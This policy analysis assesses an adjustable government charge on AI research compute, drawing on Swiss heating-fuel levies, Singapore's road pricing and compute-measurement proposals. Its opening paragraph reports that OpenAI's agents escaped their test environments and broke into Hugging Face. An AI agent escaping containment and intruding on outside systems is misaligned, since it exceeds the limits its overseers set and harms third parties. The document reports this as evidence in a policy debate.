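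Evidence of some harm to outsiders has grown stronger since the critics wrote. Parrack reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments over the summer and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. The damage was far from catastrophic, and better containment might have prevented it without slowing research, so these incidents support stricter security rules at least as much as they support a levy.

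The objections that the harm is uncertain and that people would forgo valuable benefits apply to every kind of slowdown, not just a levy. A cap, a waiting period or a limit on risk would also delay those benefits, and a government would have to believe the warnings to impose one.

### When half the cut comes back abroad

Albrecht, Michel and ITIF all predict that AI development would move abroad. Albrecht expects a tax in the United States alone to push training runs to Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere else with cheap electricity and lower taxes. ITIF goes further and says the tax "would not hinder global AI development". It observes that companies already look to Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates for data-centre sites because of opposition at home.

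Economists call this leakage. A developer can train the same model in another country. Untaxed rivals can win customers, investors and researchers from developers that have slowed down. And if American developers buy fewer chips, foreign developers can get chips sooner or more cheaply. A charge on R&D compute alone would free fewer chips for foreign developers than a tax on all compute, because American developers could use their spare chips to serve customers.

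Suppose foreign developers add one unit of R&D compute for every two that American developers give up. American developers start with 200 units and respond to the charge as before, and the government wants worldwide R&D compute to fall by 60 units.

| Charge per unit | Cut at home | Added abroad | Worldwide cut | Cost of the cuts at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 60 | 30 | 30 | $1,800 |
| $120 | 120 | 60 | 60 | $7,200 |

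If leakage is one half, meaning that half of any American cut in compute reappears abroad, a given worldwide cut requires twice the charge and costs four times as much at home. An official who measured only American compute would see it fall by 60 units at the $60 charge and stop there, although worldwide compute would have fallen by only 30 units, half the target.

The effect on risk could be better or worse than the effect on compute. If foreign developers took fewer precautions and each unit of their compute was twice as dangerous as a domestic unit, the 30 units added abroad would cancel the benefit of cutting 60 at home. With any more leakage, the charge would make the world less safe. But if the extra compute went to developers far behind the frontier, it might add very little risk.

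Nobody has measured the leakage from a charge on R&D compute, because no government has imposed one. ITIF's claim amounts to leakage of 100%, but its only evidence is that companies will build data centres abroad. Leakage would probably start low and rise, because a new site needs power, permits and a building. An official who adjusted the charge every year might therefore overestimate its effect at first.

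A government could discourage relocation by charging each American developer for all its R&D compute, wherever it is. A company that trained a model in the Gulf would then owe the same as one that trained it in Texas, provided auditors could inspect both sites. To escape the charge, the company itself would have to leave the country. The levy would still not cover rivals that were foreign from the start.

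A national cap also pushes some AI development abroad, but a charge gives developers an additional reason to leave. At $60 a unit, they lose $1,800 by cutting their use to 140 units and pay another $8,400 on the units they keep. A cap of 140 units costs them only the $1,800. The government could remove most of this difference by returning the revenue to developers in proportion to the compute they use to serve American customers. Developers would still save $60 for each unit of R&D compute they gave up, but they would lose their refund if they left.

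### How much of a lead there is to spend

An American levy would not apply to developers in China, the rival that matters most in this debate. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States is far enough ahead to slow down for a while. It puts the American lead in raw capabilities at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped altogether. Much of China's progress comes from algorithms discovered in America and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), so Chinese developers would have less to copy if American progress stopped.

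On these figures, China would need twelve months to close a gap of four to eight months, so on its own it would move at between a third and two thirds of full American speed. A charge that slowed American developers by a quarter would leave them at three quarters of full speed, which is still faster. If China came close to overtaking them, the government could drop the charge and let them speed up again.

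The project does not show how it arrived at a year, and the figure depends heavily on how much China copies. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate the capabilities that China develops at home from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. The more China develops at home, the less an American slowdown would slow it. News reports disagree about whether the gap is shrinking or growing. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that China was closing the gap, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

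The American lead is also less valuable if China can steal it. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from secure against a foreign state, so a race to superhuman AI could end with China getting the same capabilities soon afterwards. Developers that slowed down and used the time to improve security might keep a longer lead where it mattered most, but a charge on compute would not make them use the time that way.

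Parrack thinks the more important American advantage is in computing power, at about nine to one. A leading American developer has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That speedup is close to the square root of the compute ratio. If that relationship held, the American developer could cut its R&D compute by about 70% before its research slowed to the Chinese speed. The margin would shrink if China pooled its developers' compute or export controls failed, and Parrack considers both possibilities.

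All of this supports a moderate slowdown for a limited time. The AI Futures Project itself thinks the United States can gain at most about a year by acting alone, while an international agreement might gain decades. The objection about China therefore becomes stronger the longer a unilateral slowdown lasts, whether it is achieved by a charge, a cap or a pause.

### Charging for chips when they are sold

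The government cannot tax a foreign developer's research, but it can tax the chips used for it. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the world's advanced AI chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never* cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The estimate comes from an analysis cited in a policy paper by Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls. If the estimate is even roughly right, a developer that moved to Canada to escape a charge would still need to buy American chips.

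No published proposal describes such a charge in detail, but it could work like a bottle deposit. The chip's seller would collect the deposit from every buyer in every country, and buyers would get part of it back for each hour auditors confirmed the chip was serving customers. A deposit of about $110,000 a chip would match a charge of $2.50 per chip-hour over five years of constant use. Without the refund, the deposit would be a tax on all advanced computing, and the objection about steel would apply in full.

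The deposit would not apply to chips developers already own, and it would take years to affect most of the compute in use. If the official changed the rate, chips already sold would need a further bill or a refund. Buyers would also have a new reason to smuggle chips or buy them from Huawei, though Huawei can make few.

For China, the measure would add little, because American export controls already restrict what its developers can buy. It would mainly address relocation to friendly countries, where the United States has shown it is willing to control chips as well. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a new Commerce Department rule would require data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get American licences for advanced chips. The rule aims to stop China from using those chips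 remotely, but a government could use the same paperwork to collect a charge.

### Washington's position in late 2026

The American government opposes slowing AI, whether by a levy or any other means. When a reporter asked President Donald Trump about a slowdown on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for one, Trump allowed that there could be guardrails but wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Nine days later, at the United Nations, he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

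At the end of September the White House and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In his speech to Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November, Trump opposed either "any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard, or "globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The difference matters because a purely American levy could be robust without being globalist. But in both reports he went on to oppose "anything to control and stifle" the technology, which would certainly include a charge meant to slow it.

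Trump does not seem to object to taking money from AI companies. Michel notes that the president wants them to "give something back to the public". His administration might accept a tax that raised revenue without slowing AI, but pacing requires a tax that does slow it.

An agreement with China would weaken the arguments about leakage, but it looks distant. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping wants AI to remain under human control, and the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Amodei concedes a limit both countries could verify may not be achievable.

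Congress could still change the American position. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, published in September, Garekar (2026) described Congress as divided and inactive, and thought it unlikely to pass significant safety legislation before a major incident. By the end of November, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, expected the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and saw growing calls for restrictions. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, wants any federal law to leave the states free to go further. A state could try its own levy, but it would have the worst leakage of any levy, because a developer can move its training from California to Texas without leaving the country.

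## What governments have learned from charges tied to a target

No American government seems about to test an adjustable charge on AI, but other governments have used such charges on heating fuel and traffic for years. Switzerland wrote emission thresholds into law and raised a carbon levy when emissions exceeded them. Singapore raises its road charges when traffic gets too slow and lowers them when it moves freely. Both followed roughly the procedure Baumol and Oates proposed in 1971, without having to work out what a tonne of carbon dioxide or a traffic jam costs society.

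### Switzerland's levy on heating fuel

In 2005 the Swiss government wanted to charge 35 francs for each tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) from heating fuels. In 2007 Parliament chose a levy in three stages instead, according to the Swiss federal government's *CO2 levy on heating fuels to be introduced as of January 2008* (2007). The first stage, 12 francs, would apply from 2008 unless emissions from heating fuels in 2006 were at least 6% below their 1990 level. They were 4.6% below it, so the levy began. The next stages, 24 and 36 francs, depended on stricter targets for 2007 and 2008.

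Importers pay the levy on heating oil, gas and coal. Burning a litre of heating oil always releases about 2.65 kilograms of CO2, so customs officers can charge for emissions without measuring them. The first rate added 3 cents to the price of a litre. BAFU's *Imposition of the CO2 levy on thermal fuels* (2021), a page from the federal environment office, puts the current rate of 120 francs at about 30 cents a litre. Petrol and diesel are exempt, and so are some large emitters that accept a binding commitment to cut their emissions.

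The government set the later steps in the *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2012), which droit-bilingue.ch reproduces in English. Some steps had two thresholds, so that the levy rose more if emissions missed the target by more. For example, if emissions in 2014 were above 76% of their 1990 level, the levy would rise from 60 francs to 72, or to 84 if they were above 78%.

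The table gives each threshold, emissions as a share of their 1990 level, and the levy that followed. The emissions data are from BAFU's *Emissionen von Treibhausgasen nach CO2-Gesetz und Übereinkommen von Paris* (2026), which has revised some of the figures the government used at the time.

| Year of emissions | Threshold | Emissions | Emissions, corrected for weather | Levy per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
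| 2006 | 94% | 95.0% | 93.8% | 12 francs from 2008 |
| 2007 | 90% | 85.9% | 92.1% | still 12 francs in 2009 |
| 2008 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 89.6% | 36 francs from 2010 |
| 2012 | 79% | 82.0% | 82.6% | 60 francs from 2014 |
| 2014 | 76% or 78% | 69.0% | 79.0% | 84 francs from 2016 |
| 2016 | 73% or 76% | 74.7% | 75.5% | 96 francs from 2018 |
| 2020 | 67% | 61.1% | 69.5% | 120 francs from 2022 |

BAFU corrects emissions for the weather because people burn less fuel in a mild winter, whatever the levy is. It assumes that about 80% of emissions from heating oil and 60% of those from gas come from heating rooms, and adjusts that part for temperature and sunshine. If a mild year needs 80% as much heating as 1990 did, BAFU multiplies the year's heating-oil emissions by 0.8/0.8 + 0.2, or 1.2. The levy rises since 2014 were based on corrected emissions. Without the correction, the government would not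 have raised the levy in 2016 or 2022, because 2014 and 2020 were so mild.

The decision to leave the levy at 12 francs in 2009 makes sense only on figures that are not corrected for weather. Emissions had dropped sharply in 2007. *Erfreuliche Beibehaltung der CO2-Abgabe auf bisherigem Niveau* (2008), by the Swiss business federation economiesuisse, rejected an official statement that credited the levy, which had not yet started, and credited higher fuel prices instead. BAFU's present figures suggest that the drop was mostly due to the weather. Uncorrected emissions fell by nine percentage points between 2006 and 2007, but corrected emissions fell by less than two.

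A charge on R&D compute could run into the same trouble. If a shortage of memory chips held back the growth of compute for a year, developers would meet the target without responding to the charge, and compute might shoot up once the shortage ended. An official would have to decide in advance which temporary causes to correct for, and there is no simple way to measure a chip shortage.

### What the Swiss levy achieved

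Weather-corrected emissions from heating fuels fell from 92.1% of their 1990 level in 2007 to 56.7% in 2024, but the levy was only one reason. The government also subsidised building renovations, and gas and oil prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Emissions fell by about 11 percentage points between 2021 and 2024, compared with about four in the three years before, although the levy's rise to 120 francs added only about six cents to a litre of heating oil.

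To isolate the levy's effect, researchers must estimate what would have happened without it. The official evaluation, BAFU's *Faktenblatt Wirkungsabschätzung und Evaluation der CO2-Abgabe auf Brennstoffe* (2018), reports results from two models. One includes only immediate reactions to the price and gives a total reduction of 4.1 million tonnes of CO2 from 2005 to 2015. The other also includes slower reactions, such as people choosing a new heating system because they expect the levy to rise, and gives 8.6 million tonnes. BAFU attributes 6.9 million tonnes of this higher figure to the levy and the rest to other policies. By the two models' estimates, the levy lowered emissions in 2015 by 4.3% to 9.6%, mostly because people replaced heating oil with gas or renewable energy.

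Schäfer (2026), in *From Taxes to Transition*, compares Switzerland with a synthetic Switzerland, a weighted average of Luxembourg, Germany, Finland and Austria whose emissions from buildings followed a similar path before 2008. From 2008 to 2021, Swiss emissions were on average 6.5% lower than the synthetic country's. They were slightly higher between 2008 and 2010, but 12.4% lower on average from 2014 to 2021. Nearly all of the overall difference arose after the levy rose from 36 to 60 francs in 2014. The result is somewhat fragile because Luxembourg makes up a third of synthetic Switzerland, and leaving it out changes the comparison noticeably.

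Francescutto and Mathys (2022) also found no significant effect before 2014. From 2014 to 2017, house owners used up to 14% less heating fuel than in 2006 and 2007, but the effect on flat owners was smaller. House owners probably responded more because they pay the levy themselves and can decide to insulate the roof or replace the boiler.

By contrast, Ott and Weber (2022), in *How effective is carbon taxation on residential heating demand?*, found no clear short-run effect from the levy increases in 2016 and 2018. They compared households that heat with oil or gas with households that use heat pumps, wood or other sources. But their sample leaves out households that changed their heating system, and most of the savings probably came from those changes. If people respond to a levy by replacing their boilers but hardly turn down the heating, all these studies could be right.

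Ott and Weber suspect that a rise every two years is too fast for people to adapt. A government that measures emissions before households have responded to the last rise will conclude that the levy is too low, and may raise it further than necessary. Swings in the oil price also hid the rises from the people who paid them. When the levy went up in 2016, heating oil was still much cheaper than it had been two years earlier.

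For an AI levy, the years before 2014 are the most worrying part of the record. The Swiss federal government proposed 35 francs in 2005, but the levy reached that level only in 2010, and the studies find a sustained effect only from 2014. The government estimated that the late and gradual start had reduced the levy's effect in 2010 from 0.7 to 0.4 million tonnes. Switzerland could tolerate a weak start, but a country that began pacing AI with the equivalent of a 12-franc levy might not have nine years to find out what works.

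Switzerland's automatic rises have ended, and the law provides for no further increase, according to BAFU's *CO₂ statistics* (2026). The country missed the lower threshold in all four tests from 2012 to 2020, by 3.6 percentage points the first time and 2.5 the last. Baumol and Oates would have kept raising the charge, but the law capped it at 120 francs. Ott and Weber report that in June 2021, 51.6% of voters rejected a revision that would have raised the cap to 210 francs.

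At first the government returned all the revenue to the public and to businesses. In June 2009, parliament decided to spend a third of it on making buildings more climate-friendly. The levy was about to triple, and annual revenue was expected to grow from about 220 million francs to 630 million. The decision did not affect the rate, because the thresholds were already law.

### Singapore's road charges

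Singapore has charged drivers to enter busy areas since 1975. It began with a flat fee that officers enforced by hand and replaced it in 1998 with Electronic Road Pricing (ERP), which charges each vehicle that passes under a gantry. The charge varies by place and half-hour, and many roads are free for most of the day. Goh (2012), in *Electronic Road Pricing in Singapore*, stresses that the government does not intend the charges to raise revenue.

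The target is a speed of 45 to 65 kilometres an hour on expressways and 20 to 30 on other main roads. Officials measure speeds with traffic cameras and GPS sensors in taxis, and review the charges every quarter, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2017). They raise the charge on an expressway if traffic is consistently slower than 45 kilometres an hour, and lower it if traffic is consistently faster than 65, because a nearly empty road is also a waste. The Swiss rule had no such upper limit, so it could only raise the levy or leave it unchanged.

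Singapore changed the rule in 2008, as the Land Transport Authority's *Measures To Manage Road Usage* (2008) describes. It had used average speeds, but traffic had grown so heavy that a road at the minimum average speed was close to the point where traffic suddenly becomes stop-and-start. The agency switched to a stricter measure, under which traffic should move smoothly at least 85% of the time. This created a buffer, which the agency wanted because it did not know exactly when a road would seize up. A government that suspected a threshold in AI development could likewise set its target well short of it, although it would have far less idea where the threshold was.

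The agency also found that drivers had become less sensitive to the charges, whose structure had hardly changed in ten years. It doubled the usual increase from S$0.50 to S$1, and the starting charge at a new gantry from S$1 to S$2, so that each rise would visibly improve traffic. Smaller increases lower the risk of overshooting, but if nobody notices an increase, three months pass without progress.

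The new rule began in the city centre in July 2008 and reached the whole island in February 2009. The agency phased it in partly because a charge in one place affects traffic elsewhere. If fewer people drove into the centre, traffic on the roads leading there might speed up without any change in the charges on those roads.

Singapore still uses the one-dollar step. On one expressway, the charge from 8:00 to 8:30 a.m. rose from $3 to $4 in September 2024, according to the Land Transport Authority's *Revised ERP rates from 9 Sep* (2024). Traffic in that direction was still too slow a year later, and the charge rose to $5 in January 2026. It dropped to $4 for the June school holidays, when the agency expected fewer cars, then returned to $5.

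The delay between measurement and response is short for Singapore's road charges but was longer for the Swiss levy. The Land Transport Authority's *Revised ERP Rates from 2 June 2026* (2026) announced rises that were based on April traffic data and took effect on 29 June. A Swiss household that burned too much oil in January 2012 contributed to a rise in the levy two years later.

Singapore's Land Transport Authority lowers its road charges as well as raising them. The car website OneShift's *SG* (2014) lists several cuts of 50 cents or a dollar from a single review in 2014. The agency stopped charging in the Orchard shopping district in April 2020, during the pandemic. Speeds there fell below the target range in October 2025. The agency warned drivers in March and May 2026 that charges might return, and brought back a $1 weekday charge in September, according to its *Revised ERP Rates from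 7 September 2026* (2026). Officials therefore have some discretion over timing, since they waited almost a year after speeds fell below the target range before charging again.

A clear target also helps officials resist pressure. In 2026 a member of parliament asked the government to reconsider a rise in charges because petrol had become more expensive. In the Ministry of Transport's *Reviewing Implementation of Increase in ERP Rates* (2026), the acting minister replied that the charges exist to manage congestion and that traffic was still too slow. The rule already responds to petrol prices indirectly, because if expensive petrol kept enough drivers at home, traffic would speed up and the charges would fall.

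The effect of the charges is harder to judge. In September 2025 the agency was charging at fewer places and times than before the pandemic, which suggests that it does not only raise charges. But it announces new rates without publishing the speeds that followed the old ones, so outsiders cannot easily check whether each rise worked. Singapore also limits the number of cars through a quota and has invested heavily in public transport, so traffic might move fairly well even with lower charges.

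The government plans to finish replacing the gantries with a satellite-based system by January 2027. According to The Online Citizen's *ERP 2.0 can enforce speeding offences but further enhancements needed* (2026), officials are already studying how to use the new system to catch speeding drivers. AI developers might worry that a government would likewise find other uses for a meter in their data centres.

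### Water charges that paid for treatment plants

Economists who liked Baumol and Oates's idea often pointed to Germany's Ruhr valley. Regional associations there set a water quality standard for each river, charged polluters, and built treatment plants. The rivers reached the standards fairly quickly. Ruhr steelworks also used only about 2.6 cubic yards of water per ton of steel, against a worldwide industry average of 130. But that comparison measures water use rather than pollution, and water was scarce in the Ruhr anyway.

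The Ruhr associations used their charges mainly to share out the cost of treatment plants, which did much of the cleaning. They did not raise the charges by trial and error until the rivers were clean. The Dutch effluent charge, introduced by a 1970 law, also paid for treatment, but its rates eventually became high enough that many factories found it cheaper to clean up their own waste. The Dutch case is therefore good evidence that firms respond to a pollution charge, but weaker evidence that a government can use one to steer them to a target.

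A charge that has to cover costs can move in the wrong direction, rising as pollution falls. Suppose a treatment plant costs $1 million a year and factories discharge 100,000 units of waste, so the charge is $10 a unit. If the factories halve their discharges and the plant costs the same to run, the charge has to rise to $20, even if the river is already clean enough. Under a standards-and-charges approach, the government would leave the charge at $10. An AI levy that had to pay for a fixed safety budget would have the same flaw, since the rate would rise for everyone when one developer cut its R&D compute.

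Water charges also depend on what officials can afford to measure. Oates and Baumol noted that monitoring becomes more expensive with each additional property of the waste that a charge reflects, such as temperature or volume. Singapore avoids most of this expense by targeting only traffic speed, and Switzerland does so by taxing fuel.

### Carbon taxes with a trigger

American economists have proposed similar rules for a national carbon tax. In 2009 Gilbert Metcalf suggested a tax that would rise at a steady rate and switch to a faster rate whenever total emissions since the tax began exceeded a published path. Marc Hafstead, Metcalf and Roberton Williams developed the idea in 2017. Businesses would know both rates of increase in advance, and the government would have some assurance about emissions without setting a cap.

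Members of Congress proposed bills with such triggers, but none passed. Carlos Curbelo's 2018 bill would have set a charge of $24 a ton, raised it by 2% a year above inflation, and added $2 every two years if emissions exceeded the target. The Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act of 2019 would have set a fee of $15 and raised it by $10 a year, or by $15 if emissions missed the target. After ten years, the fee would have been $115 if emissions had always met the target and $165 if they never had.

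An invented example shows how much certainty a trigger of that size might add. Suppose the government wants to cut emissions by 35% in ten years but does not know whether each $10 of the fee cuts them by 2% or 4% of their original level.

| Effect of each $10 | Cut at $115, without a trigger | Cut after ten years, with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23% | 33% |
| 4% | 46% | 46% |

The trigger narrows the range of outcomes from 23 percentage points to 13. It does not guarantee the target, because the fee can rise only at a limited rate, and it does not prevent the government from overshooting. In Hafstead and Williams's simulations, adjustment rules likewise made emissions more predictable but not certain. A larger step would bring the worst case closer to the target but leave businesses less certain about the tax.

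Metcalf's trigger uses total emissions since the start of the tax because CO2 stays in the atmosphere. If a country emits too much in one year, it has to emit less later to return to the path. The Swiss thresholds applied to single years, so Switzerland didn't have to make up for the extra tonnes if it missed one. For AI, the equivalent choice is whether to set a target for the growth of R&D compute or for its level. Suppose the target was 50% growth a year and compute grew by 90% in the first year. A growth target would still allow 50% the next year. A target for the level that rose by 50% a year would allow only about 18%, because developers would have to make up for the excess.

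### Britain's carbon values

Since 2009 the British government has also based its carbon values on its climate targets. Analysts model the measures Britain would need to meet those targets and estimate the cost of cutting the last tonne, rather than charging people and observing how they respond. Departments use that figure to judge policies such as a new road or a subsidy for insulation, but most emitters never pay it.

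In 2021, after Britain adopted a target of net zero emissions by 2050, the government raised its central value for a tonne emitted in 2020 to £241, with a range of £120 to £361. The highest value is three times the lowest, which shows the weakness of the method. If the models are wrong about the cost of heat pumps or electric cars, the value is wrong too, and the error stays hidden until someone updates the model.

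Unlike trial and error, modelling produces a starting value for the charge before any further emissions. A government could use a model to choose the first charge and then adjust it to the results. The Swiss government's original proposal of 35 francs was closer to the rates that eventually worked than parliament's cautious first step. For frontier AI, however, the model would have to predict how much R&D compute developers would give up at prices they have never faced.

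### Where frontier AI differs

Trial and error works best when officials can measure the result quickly. Auditors could probably count frontier developers' chip-hours as quickly as Singapore measures traffic, if the companies gave them access.

For the charge to work, people also have to respond to it before the next adjustment. Drivers can leave half an hour earlier the next morning, but few families replace a working boiler because the price of heating oil rises by six cents. AI developers fall in between, since they can reassign chips quickly but commit to data centres long in advance.

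Singapore can correct a road charge at its next review, after a few more months of traffic jams if the charge was too low or an underused road if it was too high. A charge on frontier AI that is too low is much harder to correct, because a developer keeps the models and methods it produced in the meantime.

Rules fixed in advance helped Switzerland raise the levy tenfold over fourteen years without a new political fight before every step. But people still could not predict their own bills because, as Ott and Weber point out, increases depended on national emissions. A family could not prevent an increase by installing a heat pump.

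Frontier developers, by contrast, are so few that each could influence whether the charge rose. A rich developer with half the industry's R&D compute might push the total over the threshold if it expected the higher charge to hurt its rivals more than itself.

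## Which observable quantity could anchor the charge

A government that adjusts a charge needs an anchor, a quantity it can observe and set a target for. Singapore's anchor is traffic speed, and Switzerland's was emissions from heating fuel. For frontier AI, the candidates are the compute in the largest training runs, R&D compute, the measured capabilities of models, the number of incidents, and outside assessors' estimates of risk. A developer that pushed the industry's R&D compute over a threshold to hurt its rivals would be exploiting the government's choice of anchor.

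### Five tests

Officials must be able to measure the anchor soon enough to act on it. It should rise and fall with the danger. It should also respond to the charge, because otherwise adjusting the charge achieves nothing. And it should be hard for developers to improve the reading without reducing the danger.

Traffic speed does well on all five criteria, better than any observable quantity in AI. Cameras and taxis measure it continuously, slow traffic is itself the harm, drivers respond to the charge within days, and no driver can fake the average.

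The anchor can differ from the charge base, which is what developers pay for. In Baumol and Oates's river example, officials monitor the oxygen in the water, while factories pay for each gallon of waste. In Singapore, officials monitor traffic speed, while drivers pay to pass a gantry. Officials have to measure the charge base for each developer, accurately enough to defend the bill in court. They need to measure the anchor only for the industry as a whole, but it has to be a better guide to danger than the charge base is. A capability score would be an odd charge base, since nobody knows what one point should cost, but it might still be a good anchor.

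### The largest training runs

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates how much compute developers use to train their models. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. At the fivefold rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the total increase since 2020 is about 10,000-fold.

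Researchers usually have to reconstruct these figures. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of data, so a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. If the developer has not published the model's size, researchers can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. In a hypothetical four-month run, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. An outsider who knew only that the chips ran at between 30% and 50% of full speed could only narrow the total to between 3 and 5 × 10²⁶.

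For many recent models, outsiders lack even these inputs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, says that "in practice we often don't know the training compute". The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary is that of Grok 4 (July 2025), at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. If the trend had continued, the largest run by November 2026 would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOPs. The public record does not show whether anyone has trained a model on that scale.

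A law could require developers to report the figure, but the report might come late. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year. It expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs make little economic sense. An official who waited for a nine-month run to finish would receive the figure after the trend had more than tripled. Developers could report during a run, but the total would keep changing.

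The larger problem is that this measure can fall while models improve. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to a 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, which is further training after a model has learned from large amounts of text, and applied it to a smaller model. Under a target for the largest training run, OpenAI would have appeared to be slowing down. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned of this problem for laws that rely on training-compute thresholds, such as the European Union's 10²⁵ FLOPs.

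A charge on final training runs alone would leave most research untouched, but it would slow the search for better methods somewhat. Calero points out that some methods work only at large scale, and that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would not have achieved much. Calero keeps a cap on single runs mainly as a safeguard, because one enormous run would be harder for a developer to disguise.

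### Counting R&D compute

Nobody publishes a reliable series for R&D compute, but spending gives a rough idea of its growth. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026. Each dollar spent on AI chips also buys about 49% more performance every year. If both companies benefit from that and keep using the same share of their compute for R&D, Anthropic's R&D compute is growing about sixfold a year and OpenAI's about four-and-a-half-fold.

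Growth may slow for reasons unrelated to the charge, and an official could mistake that slowdown for the charge's effect. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and frontier developers have outpaced it by taking a larger share of the total. Suppose they have a fifth of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows fivefold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold. Their share would double every year and pass 100% in less than two and a half years, so their growth has to slow before then. Epoch AI makes the same point without these numbers.

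Larsen and Dean have the most detailed plan for measuring R&D compute. Each company would log every job run on its chips, including the chip-hours, the chip type and who or what started the job. The entry for a research job would include its code and data, and identify any other jobs or AI agents it launched. If a job ran an existing model, the log would record how much text it processed and whether the results were later used in training.

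The company would then convert the hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, because newer chips do more work in an hour. AI classifiers and human reviewers would separate the jobs that help make models more capable from other jobs. A job that helped both capabilities and safety would count as capabilities research. Capabilities research covers experiments, generating data, training, and running AI agents that help with any of these. In Larsen and Dean's sample breakdown, 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities research, about 21% serves customers, and 7% is idle.

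Companies might publish this breakdown every two weeks, after an outside auditor verified it. They would include the conversion rates between chips, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimate of the error. They would also describe perhaps 30 projects they had classified as not advancing capabilities, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be selected. Larsen and Dean want the figures eventually to be included in financial disclosures or regulated directly, so that companies would face real penalties for misreporting.

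The random sample is a useful check. If 10% of the compute in the supposedly harmless projects goes to capabilities research, the chance that at least one of 30 descriptions covers such work is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If the share is 2%, the chance is 45% in any one report but close to 100% over a year of fortnightly reports. Someone would still have to recognise the research from the company's own description.

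Larsen and Dean think the basic version would not withstand companies determined to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% even against such companies, though they base this estimate on the scheme's design, not on a trial. If the 6% is a share of a company's total compute, the error matters more under a strict target. A company that reports 64% for capabilities research might really use 70%, which is 9% more than it reported, while one that reports 15% might use 21%, which is 40% more.

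A growth target is less vulnerable to concealment than a target for the total amount of R&D compute. If a company conceals the same fraction of its R&D compute every year, the reported growth rate is still correct. To make its growth look slower, it would have to conceal a larger fraction each year.

Larsen and Dean worry in particular that a company might have research done on outside computers that its own log does not cover, or might classify capabilities research as something else. Neither requires an outright lie, because the line between capabilities research and other research is blurred. Calero would count any compute that a company controls, including compute it buys from others, if the output benefits its R&D. As a rough check, an auditor could subtract the compute that serves customers from all the compute the company owns.

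A charge would also depend on access that companies do not always grant voluntarily. METR's 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic was supposed to include a check of how the company divides its compute between capabilities and safety. According to Globaia, Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached any conclusions on it.

### When the same compute goes further each year

Even a perfect count of R&D compute would miss algorithmic progress. Researchers account for it with effective compute, the compute a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, its efficiency has tripled.

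Suppose a charge limits growth in compute to twofold a year while methods improve threefold. Effective compute still grows sixfold a year. Without the charge, compute would grow fivefold and effective compute fifteenfold. The charge would therefore lengthen the time needed for a thousandfold increase in effective compute from 2.6 years to 3.9. This 1.3-year delay is much shorter than an official might expect after seeing annual growth in compute fall from fivefold to twofold.

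The threefold rate comes from 2024 work by Anson Ho and colleagues. In February 2026, Ho gave an 80% chance that the true rate was between twofold and 50-fold, with a best guess of tenfold. At that rate, effective compute would grow twentyfold a year despite the charge.

Other estimates differ even more. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the improvement at about 1.6 times a year if data and model size stay the same. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, including gains from post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of two to six a year.

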